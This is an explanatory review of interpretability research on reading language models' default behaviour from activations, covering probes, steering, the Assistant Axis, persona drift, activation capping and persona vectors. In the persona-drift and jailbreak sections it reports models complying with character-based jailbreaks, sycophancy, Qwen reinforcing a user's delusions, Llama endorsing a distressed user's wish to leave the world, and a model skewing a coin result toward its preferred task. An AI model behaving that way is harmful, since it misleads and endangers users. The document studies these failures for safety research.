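# Reading a Language Model's Default Behaviour from Its Internal Activations

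## What a default behaviour is and how activations are read

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Instructions determine only part of that text. Someone who asks for a recipe rarely specifies whether the reply should be cheerful or curt, whether it should mention allergies, or whether it should come from a helpful assistant at all. The model fills in these details anyway. Its default behaviour is what it does, or does most often, when no instruction or unusual context leads it to do something else.

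Researchers usually learn a model's defaults by sending it many prompts and counting how often each behaviour appears. They could also record the numbers the model computes, called activations, and look for the tendency there. If that worked, a developer could check for a default without first having to get the model to produce the behaviour.

### Defaults as rates

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. A default is therefore a probability. Take some way of responding, B, and a collection of ordinary prompts:

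default rate of B = the average, over those prompts, of the probability that the response is of kind B

A measured default depends a good deal on the choice of prompts. A model's refusal rate on everyday questions is very different from its rate on requests for weapons instructions, and either could be called "how often it refuses".

The choice of B also matters. Sycophancy, for example, is the habit of siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures it as the share of correct first answers that turn wrong after the user objects. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often a model agrees with each of two opposite stances on a topic, and takes the lower rate as the degree of sycophancy. On the ethics of zoos the rates were 73% and 87%, so the model mostly agreed with whichever view the user held. A model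 could do badly on one of these measures and well on the other.

Hedging is another familiar habit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, warns against "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. But some default is unavoidable. A version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a bare request for code, which the assistant must answer with either a detailed explanation or just the runnable program.

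### Where defaults come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", with no instructions on how to respond. Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has the same base but went through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

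That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example requests and replies, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between whole responses to train the model to produce the kind people prefer, and it gives a modern chatbot much of its warmth and style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards correct answers.

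Developers write down the defaults they want, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. The article also acknowledges that the company's models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can teach behaviour that nobody intended, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly in new situations. Askell and colleagues add that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might generalise into one that puts covering itself above meeting people's needs. A published specification is decent evidence of what a developer wants, but researchers have to measure the model's behaviour to find out what it does.

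### Activations, directions and probes

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, set out the arithmetic. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token position separately. Both add their output to a running vector instead of replacing it:

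new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream. In one common seven-billion-parameter model, it holds 3,584 numbers per token. A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular text, in the residual stream and elsewhere. They differ from the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay the same from one prompt to the next.

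A good deal of research rests on the hypothesis that properties such as honesty or sentiment correspond to directions in this space, so that moving one way means more of the property and moving the other way means less. The simplest recipe for finding such a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

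v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation on the trait texts and μ₋ the average on the others. Dividing v by its own length, ‖v‖, gives a unit direction u. For a new activation h, the projection is a single number that measures how far h lies along u:

z = u · h

Suppose a model had two numbers per token instead of thousands. Responses with the trait average (3, 1), and the others average (1, 1). The difference in means is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0). A new response with activations (2.6, 4) has a projection of 1 × 2.6 + 0 × 4 = 2.6. The two averages project to 3 and 1, so the halfway point is 2. The new response is therefore on the trait side, four-fifths of the way from the average without the trait to the average with it.

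The projection ignores the second number. Both groups average 1 on that number and the new response has 4, so it may be unlike anything in either group, but even a response at (2.6, 400) would get the same score. The calculation also ignores how much responses vary within each group. If responses without the trait often reach 3 on the first number, then 2.6 is not unusual for them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a response's position on the difference-in-means line indicates its group less consistently when the two groups overlap along that line.

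Correlation between the two numbers can even reverse the classification. Suppose that within each group both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to rise together. The new response is 3 above average on the second number, so we would expect its first number to be about 2.4 above its own group's average. That would be 5.4 for a response with the trait and 3.4 for one without it, and the actual value of 2.6 is much closer to 3.4. The Fisher discriminant, a standard statistical method, corrects for correlation by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. Here it gives the direction (1, −0.8). Along this direction, the trait average scores 2.2, the other average 0.2 and the new response −0.6, which places the response clearly on the side without the trait.

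To train a linear probe, researchers label a set of activations and fit a simple classifier or regression, which learns a weight for each number. Together, these weights give the probe's direction. The usual score for a probe that separates two classes is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The choice of direction can change the AUROC a lot. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares the plain difference in means with versions that correct for spread and correlation, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models. On texts not used for fitting, the best corrected directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference reached 0.60 to 0.89.

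Unlike the methods above, sparse autoencoders don't need someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation vector. Each entry is a feature with its own direction, and people work out afterwards what it stands for. Zhang and colleagues caution that the rebuilding is imperfect, and that small errors can add up to an inaccurate picture of what the original model does.

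### Changing the activations

Recording activations leaves the model alone. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers interfere with it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In the two-number model, adding (2, 0) to a typical response without the trait moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is the trait average. Ablation instead removes part of the activation, such as the projection along (1, 0), which turns (2.6, 4) into (0, 4). Researchers can also ablate a whole component by setting its output to zero or to its average. If the behaviour disappears, something in the model depended on the removed part.

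A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping its connections intact, corrupting the rest, and checking whether the behaviour survives. The result depends on the behaviour, how they measure it, and which pair of inputs they contrast, so a circuit for refusing one set of prompts may not be the circuit for refusing in general.

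### Four tests of a reading

A claim that researchers can read a default from activations may mean several things of quite different strength. Four questions separate them:

1. Decoding beyond the text: can the property be decoded better from the activations than from the text alone?
2. Generalisation: does the reading hold on new prompts?
3. Causal effect: does changing the activations along the direction change behaviour?
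4. Natural use: does the unmodified model rely on the representation to produce the behaviour?

It is easy to forget to compare what a probe finds in the activations with what the text alone predicts. A program that counts words could predict that a model will refuse a request for help with a bomb, because the request contains the word "bomb". Finding the coming refusal in the activations would then reveal little about the model's own computation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function can extract the property from the input. They point out that word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map of geography. Careful experimental design can remove such shortcuts. For example, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a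 study of models that give in when a user objects, compares matched cases within the same question, so that a probe can't succeed merely by spotting hard questions.

A direction that beats a text baseline on one set of prompts may not beat it on the next. Each token has thousands of numbers, and when there are fewer examples than numbers, some direction will separate almost any labels, including random ones. Testing on held-out examples addresses this problem, but only for prompts of the same kind. A direction found using English trivia questions may fail on medical advice. Li and colleagues suspect that in general-purpose systems, such "local" representations, which work on only some inputs, may be the most anyone can hope to find.

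A probe can also generalise perfectly while reading a representation that has no effect on later computation. Li and colleagues describe a network that encodes a property in one part of its activations and uses only the other part in later computation. A probe would detect the property every time, but changing it would not affect the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal and treats readout plus steering as a stricter test than either alone.

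Milder versions of this extreme case are common in practice. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared directions for suppressing tool use in Llama-3.1-70B, all scaled to the same length. A linear probe separated the two kinds of internal state perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 against 0.945 for the difference in means. But steering with the difference in means reduced average tool use to 0.235, compared with 1.235 for the probe's direction and 1.755 for a probe with shuffled labels, which should be useless. Sadeghi and Becker also found that in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered best. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, while for sentiment the two were about equal.

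The two-number model illustrates a possible reason. The corrected direction (1, −0.8) classifies better, but adding twice that direction to (1, 1) gives (3, −0.6), which is to one side of the trait responses. Adding the plain difference instead gives their average. The four tests therefore aren't in a strict order, since a direction that is mediocre at detecting a trait can be better for steering it.

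Natural use is the hardest of the four to establish, because a steering vector can change a model's output by being much larger than the differences that normally occur in its activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched. They then added a steering vector built from correct prompts. This produced 54% of a reference improvement in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model, where the reference was the improvement from copying in the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts. Scaled down to that typical length, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%.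 The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and edits only the last token of the prompt. It shows that oversized and natural-sized vectors can have very different effects, but not how often they do.

The same researchers also found what looks like convincing evidence of natural use. They trained a model to track the state of a small puzzle move by move and write down each state. They then changed one hidden bit of the current state in the activations, leaving the written text alone. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Later computation evidently used the altered value, since the right continuation depended on both the edit and the move.

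No comparable set of rules predicts how an edit should change refusing or agreeing, so the evidence has to be less direct. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, warn that the components that carry the effect of steering are not necessarily the ones that produce the behaviour in an untouched model. They therefore also test the effect of changing only the projection along a trait direction, setting it to the value it takes under a contrasting instruction. A model can also rely on a direction only in part. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ablating the direction for giving in removed about a quarter of the behaviour, which suggests that the model was using that direction along with much else.

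Even a reading that passes all four tests, like the 2.6 in the example, measures the model's state on only one prompt. A default is a tendency in how the model would respond across many prompts, including ones nobody has sent. Inferring a default therefore requires readings over a range of prompts and some reason to think the range is wide enough.

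## The default persona and the Assistant Axis

Several of the habits described so far belong to the Assistant, the persona a post-trained model adopts when nobody assigns it a role. The Assistant is a helpful AI with its own tone, cautions and account of what it is. The same model can also answer as a pirate or a prosecutor on request. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the default persona lies among the others in a model's activations, and how reliably the model stays there. It studies Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all of which have publicly available weights.

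### A map of characters

The researchers used a Claude model to help draw up 275 roles, ranging from consultants and gamers to ghosts and hives. Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions given before the conversation. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Asking every question under every system prompt gave 1,200 responses per role. To record the default, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

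A model doesn't always take on the role in its instructions, so a second language model sorted the responses into those fully in character, those that showed some of the role but still identified as an AI, and those that didn't take on the role. The researchers dropped the last group. For each role, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and called each average a role vector. Many roles produced both kinds, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

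Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these vectors differ most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Only 4 of these directions, or components, account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that draws on these results. Lu and colleagues call the space that these components span "persona space". On responses to ordinary chat messages, it accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Most of the rest probably concerns the content and wording of the response.

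The first component is nearly the same in all three models. The roles' positions on it correlate at above 0.92 for every pair of models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the other. Later components differ more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs, but in Gemma it runs from chefs and bartenders to theorists and summarizers.

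The researchers added the default responses to the map only after deriving the components from the role vectors. On a scale where the outermost roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine. Nothing in the procedure forced the default to one end of the first component, so its position there is good evidence that the distinction between the Assistant and other characters is prominent inside these models. How prominent it is depends on the list of roles, though, and a list of 275 office jobs would have had a different main axis of variation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their roles are probably incomplete, but they found a similar first component using 240 traits, with conscientious and methodical at one end and flippant and bitter at the other.

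### Defining and steering the axis

The first component may not line up with the default in every model, so the researchers defined the direction they wanted directly:

Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

The axis is a difference in means, as in the two-number example. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models (1 would mean the same direction). The projection of a new response onto the axis measures how close the model is to its default.

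The default scores high on this axis by construction. Much of the separation between personas may also come from the wording of the answers, because a ghost's answer contains ghostly words and the activations are averaged over those words. A program given only the answers could probably tell a bard from a consultant too. Experiments in which researchers move the activations are more informative.

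Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually adopt while still saying that they are AIs. They asked the models questions like "Who are you?" while steering them away from the Assistant. All three models increasingly lost their AI identity, but in different ways. Qwen tended to invent a human life. For example, when it was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama was evenly split between human and nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both began writing mystical, theatrical prose.

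Steering towards the Assistant also made models harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). The researchers used 1,100 prompts that told the model to be a character who would comply, such as an eco-extremist. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked without a character. Steering reduced the rate significantly. The steered model usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, such as suggesting boycotts where it had previously suggested sabotage.

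So the axis has a causal effect on two behaviours, taking on a character and complying with harmful requests while in character. Whether the model naturally uses the axis is a harder question. For that, the size of the steering vectors relative to natural differences matters, because *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* showed that large vectors can mislead. The researchers scaled these vectors to the average length of the whole residual stream.

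### What base models already contain

The assistant that post-training creates may build on characters the model learned from ordinary text. To test this, Lu and colleagues steered the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, each with the axis from its post-trained version. A base model has no Assistant persona, so they had it continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength.

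Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. This suggests that much of the default persona comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

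The researchers also ran Gemma's base model over the responses that the post-trained version had written, and found nearly identical principal components. Because both models processed the same text, this shows that the base model can distinguish a consultant's responses from a ghost's when reading them, but not that it has any tendency to speak as either.

Two other papers also suggest that pretraining supplies the material for a default persona, while post-training makes the model act on it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors (directions for single character traits) extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to put the desired values into a persona from the first token of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against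 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

### Persona drift

A model can slip away from its usual character over a long conversation, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. To study it, they had three other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model under study in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The models under study had no system prompt.

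Coding and writing conversations stayed near the default, while therapy-like and philosophical ones moved well away from it in all three models and with all three simulated users. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model close to the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience pushed it away.

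The researchers also ran separate case studies, in which a person or another language model played users who might draw out worrying responses. In one conversation, the user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had by then moved far from its default persona, and it told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

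To find out what moves the model along the axis, the researchers turned about 15,000 user messages from the conversations in the four areas into vectors that capture their meaning. They used these vectors to predict where the model's next response would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous turn. The researchers concluded that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before.

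The 10% may look like evidence that something else drives the changes, but a model with no memory at all would produce much the same pattern. Suppose that position depends only on the latest message plus random noise, and that the message explains a share s of its variance. The change between turns then contains the effects of two messages and two lots of noise. If ρ is the correlation between the effects of successive messages, the share of the change that the latest message explains is:

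R² for change = (1 − ρ)²s / [2(1 − ρ)s + 2(1 − s)]

With s = 0.65 and unrelated messages (ρ = 0), this comes to about 0.33. But people tend to stay on one subject, and with ρ = 0.55 it drops to 0.10. We would therefore expect both results if the position simply follows the conversation from one message to the next. The results don't rule out some influence of history, because a message from the middle of a therapy-like conversation contains a lot of information about what came before it. Separating the two explanations requires sending the same message after different histories.

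In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison, but measured behaviour instead of activations. They copied the context from real coding sessions at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler but choose Python after the coding session. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like their answers were.

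This doesn't quite contradict the finding that coding keeps models near the default. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was helping with code, in conversations of at most 15 turns. Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after sessions that could involve thousands of steps. A model could behave like an ordinary assistant while debugging and still answer the next personal question differently than it would in a fresh chat. The shift was present at the earliest point measured and didn't build up over the session, so "drift" may be the wrong word for it. Its size is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, the average shift was positive or negative depending on which of the five language models they used as a judge. Steering along one axis they tried did not recover the behavioural score.

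### Is the position a stable trait?

It is hard to call a model's position on the Assistant Axis a trait, because the position can change with the next message, and a request for a how-to guide can reverse the change. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and Qwen consistently answered unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

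The way a model moves in response to messages is a better candidate for a disposition than a single projection, which is more like a reading of the model's current state. This pattern includes which messages keep the model near the default, which ones move it, and how far. It held across three models and three simulated users, though no human users took part. Measuring it requires readings from many kinds of conversation. Lu and colleagues also suspect that some aspects of the Assistant persona are in the weights but don't appear explicitly in the activations, so readings from one conversation could miss them entirely.

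A model that moves away from the default may still be acting as the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three ways of generating text in the small model Gemma-3-4B: as the Assistant, as one of four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story. They looked at features around the start of the model's turn and on the words "you" and "I", and steered with each feature to see its effect.

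The assigned personas kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four personas, including the dog. When the model wrote stories, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent, except for one from an early layer. A single axis from Assistant to role-play can't represent this difference between assigned personas and story characters.

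Two other features separated immersed role-play from the Assistant's more detached voice. Both were active in nearly all story requests and most role-play, but in only 7.7% and 4.3% of default samples. Turning them down made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part. In the default setting, one of them was active much more often when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), which fits the finding that emotional conversations move models away from the default. Gemma switched into this mode at once, while Llama-3.1-8B entered it over several turns, so the effect of conversation history may differ between models.

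### Harmful answers and activation capping

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a model's distance from its default persona predicts what it does next. In the first turn, the model answered one of ten harmless questions while playing one of the 275 roles. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness.

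Much of the remaining variation in harmfulness depends on which character the model has taken on. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Responses close to the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The axis is therefore more useful for recognising that a model is in its normal range than for predicting what it will do outside that range.

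Activation capping tries to keep the model in that range. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the model is doing, but capping acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. In the two-number model with v = (1, 0) and a threshold of 2, an activation of (2.6, 4) has a projection of 2.6. The difference from the threshold is positive, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. An activation of (1.2, 4) has a projection 0.8 below the threshold, so the formula adds 0.8 along the axis and gives (2, 4), leaving the second number unchanged.

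Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the average value for default responses. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the disturbing conversations with capping, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. The 60% figure is probably somewhat of an overestimate, because they chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same jailbreaks and tests.

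Capping is still better evidence than ordinary steering that a model uses the axis in normal operation. It moves the projection only as far as a value the model often reaches by itself, so it partly avoids the problem of oversized vectors. If restoring a normal value prevents a harmful response, the low value was probably helping to produce it. But roughly 40% of the harmful responses remained with capping, so the models can comply with a harmful request even when their position on the axis looks normal.

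### A trained change that the axis doesn't explain

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, October 2026) found a more serious limit. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI. These users mostly wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit others in another. The documents taught the models about users but did not directly train them to cooperate or compete.

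The training nevertheless changed how the models cooperated. In a trust game, a model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. When the other player had exploited others in ten earlier exchanges, models trained on the helpful users still sent $4.30 on average, and models trained on the exploitative users sent $0.08.

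The trained models had also moved away from the original along the Assistant Axis, and the ones trained on exploitative users had moved furthest. Kumar and colleagues compared the difference between the two kinds of model with the role vectors released by Lu and colleagues. One end of this difference pointed towards caregiver, optimist and altruist, and the other towards saboteur, spy and hacker. The cosine similarities were between 0.31 and 0.41 in size, while random directions reach about 0.05. Someone looking only at the activations could have concluded that training had turned one model into a caregiver and the other into a saboteur.

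Steering experiments didn't support this. Kumar and colleagues combined the role and trait vectors into one persona direction and pushed models along it by one and two times the natural difference between the trained models. This changed money transfers by at most $0.09. In a wider search over directions and layers, the largest effect was $0.42, from the Assistant Axis at layer 24, compared with a natural gap of $1.66. Capping didn't close the gap either. In the games used for that test, the two kinds of model differed by $1.77 without capping and $2.26 with it.

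The cap altered activations at a third or more of the generated positions. Kumar and colleagues caution that it may not have removed every change in persona, and steering with a much larger vector might have moved more money. But at natural sizes, these directions described the trained change without producing it. The axis can influence whether a model plays a character and complies with a jailbreak, yet explain little about how the model treats other people in a game.

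### Do models select a character?

Much of this research draws on a broader idea about post-training, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, name and defend in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people who write it and appear in it. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

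One version of the idea treats training as a kind of Bayesian updating. When a model trains on a response y to an input x, each possible character gains or loses weight according to how likely it was to respond that way:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that the character would answer x with y

Suppose a model gives 95% of the weight to a conscientious assistant and 5% to a malicious one. The conscientious one slips a security flaw into code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example with such a flaw, the malicious character has a weight of 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but this is how Marks and colleagues explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes start talking about harming humans. It also explains why the effect goes away if the training prompts ask for insecure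 code, since a conscientious assistant would then write it too and the example would be only weak evidence about character.

Their evidence includes the Assistant Axis. The default persona lies near helpful professionals, and a related direction is active in base models before any assistant exists. The two papers share an author, Jack Lindsey, so this isn't an independent assessment of the axis. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) draws out the testable prediction that examining the base model should reveal a lot about how the post-trained model behaves, or everything in the strongest form of the view.

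The strongest form of the selection view is probably false. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, although these made up less than 1% of the total in one setting. These features often concerned refusal, false information or questions about the model's emotions, which are situations where assistants have distinctive defaults. Marks and colleagues also worry about a streetlight effect. If features inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret than those learned later, researchers will mostly find inherited ones, and the evidence will seem to favour selection more than it should.

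Training can also damage a model's general ability to play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to versions of GPT-4o under 100 assigned personas. Training on insecure code raised the measure of variation between personas by 88% and lowered the measure of consistency by 77%. Training on secure code lowered consistency by 57%. This suggests that training on insecure code did more than replace the default character, because a model with only a new default should still play the assigned personas about as well as before.

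The selected character may also be too vaguely defined to determine how the model behaves. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that developers never defined the Assistant coherently, and that models fill in the missing parts with patterns from pretraining and from conflicting examples of assistant behaviour. On this view, drift is unsurprising in a conversation about grief or consciousness, because developers wrote very little about how the character should handle such topics.

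Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the character. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve some result, such as keeping users engaged, even if no single character wants it. Reading the Assistant's traits from activations would then give an incomplete account of the system's defaults. Marks and colleagues also expect that the case for post-training as selecting an existing character may weaken as developers do more of it, since the model has more opportunity to learn behaviour that no character in the pretraining text showed.

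In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, a default preference appeared in text the model wrote as the user. They wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin came up heads and one it disliked if the coin came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations, including ones where tails was the better outcome, the model favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model gave both results about equal probability. Task preferences do vary with the persona, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests a probe for them across several personas. In the coin experiment, though, the preference came from post-training and affected text in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues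 suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired the preference. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

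## Fifty-three traits in two models: which are defaults

The Assistant Axis summarises the default persona in a single number. Identifying the traits that make up that persona requires a separate direction for each trait. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to produce these directions automatically from a trait's name and a short description. In July 2026, another group of researchers applied the method to 53 traits, from empathy to sarcasm, and tried to determine which ones two models show by default.

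### How researchers build a persona vector

Chen and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a news article on the research, describes how they computed a "persona vector" for each trait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of contrasting system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and 40 questions that could bring out the trait. The model under study answered each question ten times under each prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for responses that showed the trait and for those that didn't.

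Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, apply the same pipeline to other traits and describe it in more detail. They use five pairs of system prompts, build the vector from 20 of the questions, and test it on the other 20. This gives up to 1,000 responses for each side of the prompt pairs. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores responses from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers pick the layer at which the vector works best.

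Chen and colleagues used the vectors to predict how strongly the next response would show a trait. They projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector, and higher projections generally went with stronger expression of the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) ran a similar check with system prompts written for five levels of each trait. It found a generally linear relationship, but a weak one for hallucination. But these prompts openly called for the trait, so anyone who read them could have made the same prediction.

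The vectors can also help predict the effect of fine-tuning. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, the model first writes its own answer, y′. With a for the activation and v for the persona vector:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The calculation compares how the training answers and the model's own answers project onto a trait vector. If a training answer projects to 5 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer projects to 4.5, training on the example will change little, but if the model's own answer projects to 1, the example will pull the model towards sycophancy. Across eight datasets, larger differences were associated with larger increases in the trait after training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then expressed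 the trait.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the projection difference independently. The researchers mixed harmless training examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as wrong medical advice, and ranked all the examples by their expected effect on traits such as evil. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. In many settings, the projection difference did about as well as influence functions, which estimate each example's effect from gradients, and it took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161. Their own method, which combines persona vectors with gradients, did best but was no faster than influence functions.

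### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

The 53-trait study covered Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Of the traits, 17 concern how a clinician treats a patient, 9 how an AI agent carries out tasks, and 8 how a teacher treats young children. The other 19 are generic, such as optimism and sarcasm. The researchers steered the models towards each trait at strengths from 0 to 2.5, usually at five layers, and had a judge model score the responses from 0 to 100. They then calculated two quantities:

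baseline = average score without steering

gain = average score at strength 2.5 − baseline, averaged over layers

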